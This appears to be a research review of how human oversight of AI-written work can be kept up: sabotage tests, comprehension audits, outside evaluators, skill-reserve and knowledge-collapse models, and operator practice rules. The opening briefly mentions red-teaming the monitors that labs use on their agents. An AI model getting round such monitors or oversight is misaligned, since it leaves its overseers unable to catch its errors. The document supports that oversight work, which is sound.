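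The sabotage test is like planting errors for a human reviewer to find, but it tests the whole oversight system. METR has already published work on red-teaming (deliberately trying to get past) the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their agents.

Bodkin and colleagues object that such metrics don't establish when a company should stop. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on automation, but neither has set a level at which it would limit its use of agents. The companies also don't measure whether their staff understand what the agents produce.

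### Decisions in few hands

If automation greatly reduces the number of researchers, a handful of people could decide to develop and release dangerous capabilities with few checks on them. Chan and colleagues raise this as a separate risk, which could arise even if every remaining researcher were an excellent reviewer. When a training run needs 200 people, each of them has a chance to notice a problem, object to it or refuse to help, but if agents allow five people to do the same run, only those five have that chance.

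This is a prediction, and nothing published by Anthropic or OpenAI shows that it has happened. OpenAI's assurance that people still make the important decisions doesn't address it, because that would be true even if only five people made them. A company could provide better evidence by publishing how many people must approve a training run or a release, and how many of them can block it.

### Comprehension audits

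Bodkin and colleagues propose checking whether a company's researchers still understand their work by asking them to explain it. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting at short notice. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and lasts up to about 90 minutes. Researchers can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

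Whoever directed AI-written research and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, even if agents wrote every line. They must know in depth how the work is designed, how the code behaves and why they made their choices. They also need a good grasp of the findings and the analysis, but they don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since often nobody knows.

If a team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands the work. If the team failed repeatedly, it could not release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected earlier releases.

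Auditors would check a sample, partly chosen at random. If a share *f* of all work would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would therefore almost certainly reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but they could more easily miss a smaller problem. Even if a company passed 22 random audits in a row, up to about 13% of its work could fail (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

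Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take two full-time auditors three months. That is about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit. Company staff would spend only 150 hours on the trial. But auditors need the same expertise as the researchers they question, so most of the hours would come from people who are already scarce.

The audits have other weaknesses. Researchers might study for them, although short notice makes that harder. A team can also pass while being wrong, because the auditors grade understanding and do not count errors of scientific judgement as failures. Only one person on the team has to be able to answer each question, so a team of ten would pass even if its oversight depended entirely on one engineer who understood everything. If that engineer left, Bodkin and colleagues would give the others about two months to relearn an important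 system before they could keep changing it. Auditors could expose this dependence by recording how many people could answer each question.

No AI developer had tried comprehension audits when Bodkin and colleagues proposed them. Even a trial with no failures would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the staff understood their work or that the auditors asked the wrong questions.

### Outside evaluators

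Anthropic and OpenAI have let outsiders see much more of their work. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

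METR's work at Anthropic shows what this access can add. Between August and October, its staff examined internal data and test scores for unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic employees. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speedup. METR considered both figures uncertain.

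METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Other experts cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible. But METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several reasonable interpretations. Only people with access can argue about which is right, so other experts, however skilled, add no oversight capacity here.

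Outside evaluation also depends heavily on a few organisations. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. Adding up the evaluators working with each company could therefore count the same people several times. Bodkin and colleagues describe the supply of organisations with the necessary expertise as new and relatively small. They add that most rely on developers' voluntary cooperation, which could make them reluctant to report failures.

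Demand for outside auditors is about to grow. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by the end of the month, under voluntary commitments to the White House. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The number of experts needed depends on what the auditors check. A programme of 22 comprehension audits a quarter at each of the six companies would occupy 12 full-time auditors. If each company had ten research teams and wanted the same assurance about every one, it would take 120. Audits that check only whether a company has suitable management processes need far less research expertise. Anthropic and OpenAI already hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard of this kind that does not cover what their staff understand.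 If similar audits satisfy the new requirements, companies could comply without anyone new examining their research.

The obvious people to recruit for audits of the research itself work at AI developers. A researcher who leaves Anthropic to join an evaluator does not add to the number of people able to check such work, and Anthropic loses a reviewer with hands-on knowledge. The researcher does become more independent, because they no longer answer to the managers whose work they examine, and they can compare several companies. Their hands-on knowledge will go out of date unless evaluators keep close access to current research or regularly recruit people who have just left it. To increase the number of qualified people, evaluators would also have to train people from outside the field, which takes time from the experts now doing the audits.

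## How much human skill must be kept in reserve

Automated checkers sometimes fail, for example when the service goes down or the work changes so much that the software no longer detects errors in it. People then have to check the work themselves, using whatever skill they have kept. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of how large this reserve of skill should be. In the model, an organisation that gets a better checker keeps less human skill, even if its managers foresee this loss of skill and bear the full consequences of every missed error.

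### Why a better checker can leave a smaller reserve

The model adds up three sources of evidence about a piece of work: basic evidence that needs no special expertise, such as whether a program runs; the automated checker's output; and whatever an expert notices. Expertise decides many cases when the checker contributes little, but when the checker contributes nearly everything, an expert has little to add, so the organisation gains little by keeping people expert.

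Skill also fades, by 15% per period in the model's main illustration. The organisation can maintain it by leaving some routine work to people as practice, which is slower than automating that work, or by paying for separate training. It weighs the lost speed and the training expense against the harm from missed errors. The checker is down 20% of the time. On average, it works for about 33 periods and is then down for about eight. Gan and Gan chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

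The table compares three organisations that differ only in their checker. Each has gone a long time without an outage, and 5% of sound items trigger a false alarm.

| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the checker would catch alone | 44% | 80% | 99% |
| Routine work left to people as practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
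| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught after 5 periods of outage | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Errors caught after 10 periods of outage | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, the organisation drops routine practice and keeps only a little training. Its people catch 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails, not much better than the 12.6% that people without specialist training would catch. They recover quickly because the organisation starts retraining at once and the training takes effect in the next period, but real experts often take much longer to train.

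The strongest checker is still worth having, because over a long run of working periods and outages, the organisation that uses it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. But during outages alone it misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. The long-run averages assume that errors are no more common during an outage. That would be wrong if, for example, one software update both disabled the checker and introduced new faults. An organisation that planned on the averages would then keep too small a reserve.

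A checker's average uptime is also a poor guide to how much skill to keep. Two checkers can both be down 20% of the time, one in many short outages and the other in a few long ones. Skill built during a short outage may come too late to help, but skill built during a long one will probably still be useful in the next period. In the model, organisations therefore have more reason to rebuild skill once a long outage has begun, and less reason to build it while the checker works.

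### Measuring skill with d′

The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", combines a reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates into one measure of skill that does not depend on how readily the reviewer flags items. Suppose every item arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer. The levels for sound items form a bell curve, and those for faulty items form an identical curve further to the right. The reviewer flags everything above a chosen level. Moving that level changes both rates but leaves the distance between the two curves the same. That distance, in standard deviations, is d′:

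d′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, so *z*(0.5) is 0. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound items has a d′ of 1.81. A reviewer who catches 50% and wrongly flags 3.5% has almost the same d′, so the two are about equally skilled, but the second is less willing to flag items.

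Suppose an organisation wants its reviewers to catch 90% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate. Since *z*(0.90) is about 1.2816 and *z*(0.05) is about −1.6449, the reviewers need a d′ of about 2.926.

Independent sources of evidence add up when d′ is squared:

total d′² = basic evidence + human skill + checker

In the illustration, basic evidence contributes 0.25. Reaching a d′ of 2.926 without a checker requires a total of 2.926² = 8.56, so human skill has to contribute the other 8.31. In the organisation with the middle checker, human skill contributes 2.46, less than a third of that.

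The same equation shows how skill becomes less valuable as checkers improve. The next table shows the effect of adding one unit of skill to reviewers who have 2.46, again with a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Checker | Errors caught with 2.46 units of skill | Errors caught with 3.46 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| Weakest | 72.0% | 78.7% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 93.5% |
| Strongest | 99.6% | 99.7% |

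An extra unit of skill lets a person catch another 11 errors in every 100 without a checker, but only about one more in every 1,000 with the strongest checker, which may be too few to justify the practice.

### When people and checkers complement each other

People and checkers are substitutes if improving one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. In this model, they are always substitutes when the organisation accepts false alarms on more than about 2.3% of sound items. If it accepts fewer, they can be complements while detection is still low.

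At a 1% false-alarm rate, for example, reviewers flag an item only if the evidence is very strong. If the total d′² is 1, they catch 9.2% of errors. Raising d′² to 2 adds 8.8 percentage points, and raising it to 3 adds another 9.5, because each increase brings more errors close to the threshold for flagging. More evidence of one kind therefore makes the other kind slightly more useful. This exception matters mainly for weak checkers. Gan and Gan prove that even with a strict limit on false alarms, improving a checker reduces investment in skill if the checker and the basic evidence already catch at least half of the errors.

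People and checkers can also be complements for reasons not included in the model. Software that flags an odd pattern of payments may help only an accountant who knows the innocent explanations. If improving such software makes expertise more valuable, firms have a reason to keep more of it. Another assumption of the model is that people and the checker do not tend to miss the same errors.

No study has yet tested whether better checkers lead organisations to let skill decline. The colonoscopy and pilot findings are compatible with the idea but do not isolate the cause.

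### How large the reserve must be

An organisation that discovers a shortage of skill during an outage can start training people, but it has to make decisions before the training takes effect. Suppose it needs 1 unit of skill at all times, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to take effect. Existing skill then has to cover the decision at the start of the outage and the next three.

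| Skill at the start | After 1 period | After 2 periods | After 3 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

Since 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting skill is left after three periods, the organisation must begin with 1 / 0.729 = 1.372 units. The general rule is:

starting skill = required skill / *q*^(*L* − 1)

Here *q* is the share of skill that survives each period, and *L* is the number of periods before new training takes effect. A longer delay requires a larger reserve. If training took eight periods instead of four, the organisation would need 2.09 units.

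The earlier target was to catch 90% of errors. Under this rule, reviewers who could catch exactly 90% when the checker failed would catch 81% three periods later. To stay at or above 90% for all three periods, they would have to start at about 96%.

Training already under way reduces the reserve an organisation needs. If trainees who started earlier add 0.1 units each period, they replace what the others lose, and 1 unit is enough. The rule may also overstate the reserve needed for long outages, because reviewers who check everything by hand get plenty of practice. But a firm with high staff turnover needs a larger reserve than tests of forgetting would suggest, because it also loses skill when experts leave.

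### What can stand in for skill

During an outage, reviewers can flag items more readily. If the organisation with the strongest checker accepts false alarms on 20% of sound items instead of 5%, it catches 50.6% of errors when the checker first fails, up from 21.5%. The skill needed to catch 90% falls by almost half, from 8.31 to 4.26. But out of 900 sound changes to a program, reviewers would wrongly flag 180 instead of 45, and someone would have to investigate each flagged change or hold it back.

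The extreme version of this is to delay every decision until the checker works again. A software company can often postpone a release for a week, but a hospital cannot hold back urgent scans. Delay also requires enough reviewer time later to clear the backlog.

A second checker can also reduce the skill reviewers need. If a backup as good as the middle checker keeps working, reviewers need only 2.06 units of skill to catch 90% of errors. This holds only if the backup doesn't share the main checker's blind spots or depend on the same outdated reference document.

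An organisation can choose among these options by first setting a minimum standard, such as catching at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. In the illustration, the organisations with the two weaker checkers already meet this standard, so it adds no cost. With the strongest checker, it raises the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors by 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period, which is still a third less than the 1.203 with the middle checker. Unless the strongest checker costs much more to buy, an organisation could adopt it, maintain the reserve of skill and still have a lower total cost than with the middle checker.

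Organisations may not voluntarily keep enough skill in reserve, because customers or the public often bear much of the harm. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears all of it, and catches 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails.

In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) propose that before firms automate a role, they score it for the know-how and the manual fallback that would be lost, and keep the role human if either risk is too high. They work at the bank Santander's AI lab and set the weights by internal consensus, so the scores depend heavily on their judgement.

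### Reliable AI and mobile workers

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) also finds that firms may deliberately let skill decline. In its model, workers perform a task less well than the AI does when it is working, so keeping them involved lowers output today but preserves their skill for when the AI fails. The model separates the AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works).

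If workers cannot change employers, the firm gives them less practice when it expects AI to become more reliable, because it will need them less often. Expected improvements in capability make no difference, since human skill matters only when the AI is off, as with a remote specialist who helps a driverless car only when it gets stuck. In Gan and Gan's model, people also contribute while the checker works, like a radiologist who reads every scan with software, so a more accurate checker reduces the value of skill even if it stops working just as often.

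Rarer failures also make skill harder to maintain, since workers in the model learn partly by taking over when the AI fails. To keep their skill steady, the firm must route this share of the work through them:

share of work = *γ* / (*γ* + *φ* × *π*)

Here *π* is the chance that the AI fails, *γ* is the rate at which workers lose skill, and *φ* is the rate at which they learn. With *γ* = 0.3 and *φ* = 0.5, values that Singh and colleagues use in their examples, the share rises from 57% when the AI fails 45% of the time to 92% when it fails 5% of the time. A more reliable AI therefore gives the firm less reason to offer practice, even though workers need more of it.

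When firms compete for workers, they may offer practice to attract people who can move, since those people prefer jobs that build their skills. Under this competition, more reliable AI can either raise or lower the amount of practice. Competition can also shift practice away from the least skilled workers, who are the cheapest to turn into a useful fallback, toward those who are already nearly as good as the AI. If that happened among reviewers, the reserve of human skill would be concentrated in fewer people.

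But a firm can gain by hiring people its competitors have trained. In one example with two otherwise identical firms, one keeps its workers fully involved, while the other leaves the work to AI and builds no skill. The second firm earns more per worker, 7.732 compared with 7.465. The model has only two periods and invented values, so it can show that this outcome is possible but not how common it is.

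### Testing a reserve

A firm can measure its reserve of human skill by testing whether reviewers catch planted errors, as long as they take some of the tests without the checker. The firm should plant the errors in work that experts have already verified, use new cases each time, and include cases without errors to count false alarms.

Gan and Gan show how to separate people's contributions from those of software. These would be the results for the organisation with the middle checker.

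| Who takes the test | d′² | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| People without specialist training, no checker | 0.25 | Basic evidence |
| Reviewers without the checker | 2.71 | Basic evidence and human skill |
| Checker alone | 6.25 | What the checker could contribute |
| Reviewers with the checker | 8.96 | Everything together |

The checker raises the reviewers' score from 2.71 to 8.96, a gain of 6.25, which equals its score alone. If the reviewers had scored only 7 with it, about 2 units of its evidence would have gone unused or duplicated theirs. They might be missing the same errors as the checker, or trusting it when they should have overruled it. The firm couldn't tell from this test which problem it had, but the shortfall would be a reason to look for automation bias. Testing the checker alone on recent work can also reveal that it has become less accurate, even if it hasn't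 failed outright.

The tests have to be large to detect one period's loss of skill, which is about 0.37. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the 2.71 in the table would have a standard error of about 0.8. That is precise enough to tell these reviewers from a team that meets the 90% target, which would score 8.56, but not to detect the loss. Adding sound cases helps most when the false-alarm rate is low, because most of the uncertainty then comes from the small number of false alarms.

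The firm can measure how quickly skill fades by repeating the test. If reviewers' skill score fell from 4.0 to 2.9 over three periods without practice, they kept about 90% of their score each period, since (2.9 / 4.0)^(1/3) ≈ 0.90. That drop could easily be chance in a test of 200 cases, so the firm would need to combine results from many people or wait longer between tests. It should also record how long trainees take to become competent, because the reserve rule depends on that time.

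Even a large test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. It could also overstate the reserve of human skill if the cases are too familiar. When a checker fails because the work has changed, reviewers have to handle that new work, so some test cases should come from new projects or unusual clients.

Gan and Gan propose giving a checking tool to teams in random order and periodically testing everyone without it, to find out whether using the tool causes skill to decline. Randomly assigning extra training to some teams would show whether training prevents any decline.

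### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

US regulators already require operators at nuclear power reactors to stay in practice. Under federal regulations (eCFR), each operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter, a total of 56 or 60 hours. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming their duties.

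Operators must also pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each retraining cycle, which lasts at most two years. Each year they practise responding to a list of events, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, using a simulator where necessary. The simulator practice matters most for keeping skill in reserve, because an operator could work for years without seeing any of these events.

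These were the rules in August 2026, and the required hours could change. A presidential order of May 2025 gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission 18 months to finish revising all its regulations, according to the commission's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*.

US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in their type of aircraft within the past 90 days, but this rule does not measure how much of each flight they flew by hand. As Gan and Gan recount, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to give pilots more manual flying because manual handling errors had increased. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually and had no process to ensure that pilots who used automation kept their manual skills.

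A company that encourages its reviewers to practise without AI could make the same mistake. To avoid it, the company would need to log which items people checked unaided, rather than rely on job titles such as "senior reviewer".

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The EU AI Act requires competent overseers for high-risk systems but does not specify how they should stay competent. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design each one so that people can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

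Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them, according to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. This duty presumably lasts as long as the system is in use, so a hospital whose overseers had lost their skill could be breaking the law. But the Act doesn't require hospitals to test overseers without the AI, which would reveal the loss.

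Neither article applies yet. An amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex and in effect since July 2026, postponed them without changing their wording. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

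The amendment also clarified a separate duty, already in force, to support the AI literacy of staff. Companies do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

Officials could still use the delay to make the competence requirement more specific. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), a legal blog post, explains that the delay gives a standards committee time to set out how providers can comply. The European Commission is also due to issue guidelines on both articles of the Act. These guidelines could recommend that deployers repeatedly test overseers without AI and have a plan for when the AI system is unavailable or wrong.

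### What practice rules would cost reviewers of AI work

For reactor operators, the required shifts are mostly part of the normal job. Reviewers of AI work would have to set the time aside, because checking without AI is slower. Suppose a reviewer works 520 hours a quarter and spends 56 of them checking without AI. If a check takes an hour unaided and half an hour with AI, the reviewer completes 56 checks in that time instead of 112. Doing the other 56 with AI would take 28 hours, or about 5% of the quarter. A team of ten would lose roughly half of one reviewer's time.

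The firm can learn from those hours by running the checker on the same items afterwards and comparing the results. Errors that only the reviewer found would show what the checker misses, and those that only the checker found would show where reviewers need practice.

Testing could take more time than practice. At an hour per case, an unaided test of 200 cases takes 200 hours. Ten reviewers could share it at 20 hours each, but the result would measure the team's skill rather than each person's. Testing each reviewer separately with the same precision would take nearly a tenth of their working year, not counting the time experts need to plant errors and verify the sound cases. Smaller individual tests could still identify people who had lost most of their skill. A professional body could also prepare one set of cases for many firms, as long as it replaced them often enough that reviewers could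 not learn the answers.

A rule that only counted hours would be cheaper, but reviewers could easily satisfy it without learning anything, since they can approve unaided work after a quick glance. Gan and Gan suggest combining a minimum amount of unaided checking with a periodic test and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors reviewers must be able to catch, so a team that kept its skill with little practice would need fewer hours. A firm with overloaded reviewers would still have to find those hours.

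## Is there a tipping point?

Reviewers who are too busy to practise may also be too busy to train newcomers. With fewer newcomers, each remaining reviewer has more to check and less time to teach. In theory, this can start a decline that the pool of experts cannot stop on its own. But nobody appears to have measured a tipping point for AI oversight, and the best-known cases of lost expertise are not of this kind.

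### Minimums, tipping points and lasting losses

A warning that there will soon be too few experts can mean three things. One is that a task requires a minimum number of experts. A hospital that wants two radiologists to read every scan can't do so with one, but it can resume the day it hires a second. The reserve of skill in Gan and Gan's model is also a minimum, with an allowance for training time.

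A tipping point is a level below which the pool of experts keeps shrinking unless outside intervention stops it, because the shortage itself causes further losses. The pool can decline for a long time without a tipping point, and the equation behind the Missing Junior Loop does not have one.

A loss can also be slow or impossible to reverse even if it was not self-reinforcing. A company that closes a laboratory, for example, loses the staff at once and may need years to rebuild their expertise.

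A firm with fewer experts than the minimum has to fill the gap and keep it filled, whereas a temporary effort can bring a pool of experts above its tipping point for good. If lost expertise would be hard to rebuild, most of the useful work comes before the loss, such as keeping records and making sure a few people stay in practice.

### A pool that stops replacing itself

In an invented example, a firm's experts each work 1,600 hours a year. Review takes 140,000 hours a year and comes first, and the experts spend whatever time is left on training. Each newcomer needs 2,000 hours of mentoring and becomes an expert the next year. Every year, 10% of the experts leave. If the firm has *N* experts, then:

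experts next year = 0.9 × *N* + (1,600 × *N* − 140,000) / 2,000 = 1.7 × *N* − 70

With exactly 100 experts, the firm has 20,000 hours left for mentoring, enough to train ten newcomers to replace the ten people who leave.

| Year | Starting with 105 | Starting with 100 | Starting with 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108.5 | 100 | 91.5 |
| 2 | 114.5 | 100 | 85.6 |
| 3 | 124.6 | 100 | 77.0 |

The gap between the number of experts and 100 grows by 70% a year in either direction, because each missing expert also takes away the hours that would have trained most of another. A real firm would stop training once it had enough people, so growth would level off, but nothing similar stops the decline. Once the pool falls to 85.6 experts, the firm can't finish its review and has no time left for training, so the pool loses a tenth of its members every year.

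A firm needs at least 87.5 experts to complete the review, well below the tipping point of 100. A firm that starts with 95 therefore finishes all its checking that year and the next, although its pool is already shrinking and will keep shrinking without help. Managers who watched only for missed reviews would learn of the problem two years late.

The tipping point depends on the workload and on how quickly people leave:

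tipping point = review hours / (hours per expert − share leaving × mentor hours per newcomer)

| Change to the example | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Review takes 10% more hours | 110 |
| 15% of experts leave each year | 108 |
| The firm hires seven trained experts a year from outside | 90 |
| The firm postpones 5% of its review every year | 95 |
| Automated checks remove 20% of human review | 80 |

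A growing pool of 105 experts would start to shrink if the volume of work rose by 10%. Outside hiring lowers the tipping point and stops the pool from disappearing, because seven hires a year would sustain 70 experts even if the firm trained nobody. But those hires usually come from other firms, so they don't help the profession as a whole.

Automated checks lower the tipping point the most in this table, but only while they work. With the checks working, the tipping point is 80, so the firm can safely let its pool shrink to 85 experts. If the checks then fail for a long time, the tipping point returns to 100, and the firm has too few experts to finish its review, let alone train anyone.

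The decline reinforces itself only because the firm puts review ahead of training. A firm with 95 experts could instead set aside 19,000 hours for mentoring, leave 7,000 hours of review undone and hold its pool at 95. If it left 17,000 hours undone for one year, it could train enough people to return to 100. Recovery is easier if the firm can drop the undone work rather than postpone it, because a pool of exactly 100 has no spare hours to clear a backlog.

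Firms may well choose to check less, as the customer-support software company in He and colleagues' study did. A company that does this may never reach a tipping point in its number of experts, but more of its AI-written work goes unchecked.

### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a different kind of tipping point. In its mathematical model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the specific case, such as one patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case has no value without the general knowledge.

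People who work on their own problems find answers for themselves and can add a little to shared knowledge. For example, an engineer who tracks down a rare bug fixes one system and can also publish an explanation that helps others. In the model, people make the effort only for the private answer, because each person's contribution to shared knowledge is too small to affect their own results. When an AI agent supplies that answer, they have less reason to make the effort, so they contribute less to shared knowledge. Existing knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes.

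The stock of shared knowledge, *X*, changes from one period to the next by this rule:

next *X* = 1 / (*Σ*² + 1 / (*X* + *k* × *I* × *e*))

Here *e* is each person's effort, *k* is how much a unit of effort adds to shared knowledge, and *I* is how widely people pool what they learn. *Σ*² is how much the world changes each period. *X* measures precision, so a higher value means people can estimate the state of the world more accurately. If *Σ*² is 0.25 and nobody makes any effort, *X* falls from 2 to 1.33 after one period and to 1 after two.

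Whether knowledge can collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. In the model, the burden of effort *e* is *e*^*α* / *α*. If *α* is close to 1, each extra unit of effort is hardly more burdensome than the last, so people respond strongly to small changes in the reward. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that zero knowledge is a stable trap if *α* is below 1.25. When *α* is 1.25, a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third.

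This limit is easiest to explain when little knowledge is left. Halving the stock then cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. It also lowers the effort people choose, since knowledge of their own case has become less useful. If *α* is 1.2, the effort they choose falls to about 18% of its previous level, which is less than the quarter needed, so knowledge keeps falling. If *α* is 1.5, it only halves, and knowledge recovers.

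When *α* is above 1.25, knowledge recovers from any level above zero, though more accurate AI still leaves less of it in the long run. When *α* is below 1.25 and the AI is not too accurate, there is a tipping point. Knowledge settles at a healthy level if it starts above that point and decays to nothing if it starts below. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond some accuracy the healthy level no longer exists.

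The next table shows solutions to these equations for invented values: *α* = 1.1, *Σ*² = 0.25 and *k* = 1. The solutions assume that decisions have value only if people get both kinds of knowledge right. Without effort or AI, people know their own case with a precision of 1, and each unit of effort adds 4 to that precision. AI accuracy is measured on the same precision scale.

| AI accuracy | Pooling (*I*) | Tipping point for shared knowledge | Healthy level |
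|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.42 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 100 | None: always collapses | None |
| 0.2 | 200 | 0.80 | 2.3 |

When *α* is 1.1, effort is extremely sensitive to its reward, so even this slight help from AI causes a collapse. Doubling the pooling restores a healthy level with the same AI. Acemoglu and colleagues find that better pooling always makes people better off, but more accurate advice helps only up to a point.

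They therefore consider making AI advice less precise by adding random noise to it. A regulator would first withhold the advice until shared knowledge had recovered, then allow it up to the accuracy that makes people best off in the long run. In the example, suppose the stock of shared knowledge has fallen to 0.5 and AI accuracy is 0.1. The stock is below the tipping point of 0.70, so it will decay. Without AI the tipping point is 0.42, so withdrawing the advice lets the stock recover, and the regulator can restore the advice once the stock passes 0.70. If the stock had already fallen to 0.3, it would keep decaying even without AI.

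The best accuracy may also be close to the accuracy that causes collapse. When people pool knowledge very widely, the best accuracy approaches 1/*α* of the collapse level, which is more than 80% whenever a stable collapse is possible. A regulator who aimed for the best accuracy but overestimated the collapse level by a quarter could cause the collapse.

This model describes shared knowledge, not the number of reviewers. Everyone in it is identical, and nobody specialises in checking or trains anyone else. The model is relevant to oversight only if reviewers depend on what other people publish, such as explanations of software faults or reports of unusual medical cases. That is plausible, but a company could lose half its reviewers while shared knowledge stayed intact.

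### Objections to the collapse model

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model leaves out older people who teach regardless of what they personally gain. The title comes from anthropological research on how grandmothers help younger generations survive. Senior doctors and engineers who care about their apprentices or their reputation would keep adding to shared knowledge even if AI answered all their own questions. Their steady contribution means that knowledge could never fall to zero.

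Acemoglu and colleagues similarly find that a steady supply of synthetic data, which AI generates without human effort, prevents a fall to zero. Robbins points out that senior teachers would have the same mathematical effect. Synthetic data works best where software can verify the results, as in games and formal proofs.

But a floor above zero can still be very low. Suppose senior people add 0.01 units a period in the second row of the table. The tipping point falls from 0.70 to about 0.66, and a stock that starts below it settles at about 0.2, less than a tenth of the healthy level. A contribution of 0.04 would remove the trap. So Robbins's objection holds if senior people contribute enough, which depends on how many there are and how much time they have. In the staffing example, the experts may want to teach but have no hours left after review.

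Robbins also proposes jobs in which senior practitioners audit AI output over long periods and use the failures they find to improve standards and training data. This would add to both shared knowledge and oversight, but firms would have to fill the jobs from the same limited pool of experts.

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) accept that people may contribute too little to shared knowledge but doubt that a collapse must follow. Their main criticism is that nobody has measured how much people reduce their effort. Licensing, liability and professional pride keep doctors and lawyers learning even when AI answers well, so some fields could be at risk while others are safe.

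They also object that the model assumes AI produces no general knowledge, and cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. This criticism applies to the main model, but the synthetic-data version relaxes the assumption. Another objection is that people have feared for human thinking since Plato warned about writing. Those false alarms are weak evidence here, because writing stored people's reasoning, whereas an agent can do the reasoning for them. A stronger objection is that no developer wants to make its own product worse. This favours better pooling, which universities and professional bodies can organise without an international agreement.

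Kallel and El Louadi suggest testing the theory by checking whether AI advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. That would test their simplified account better than the original model, in which AI stays just as accurate about individual cases while people lose the general knowledge that makes its advice useful. A better test of the original model would measure what people in those fields still understand.

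### Fogbank

The US government once had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its nuclear warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began planning to refurbish one type, the W76, and needed a new supply of Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by congressional auditors, the NNSA had kept few records of how its staff made the material in the 1980s. Almost everyone with the expertise had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

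The agency recognised the risk early. It planned to build a new plant, allow two years for test production, experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime and develop a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for testing. The agency also did less work in the pilot plant than planned, and it put off the substitute until 2007 because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again.

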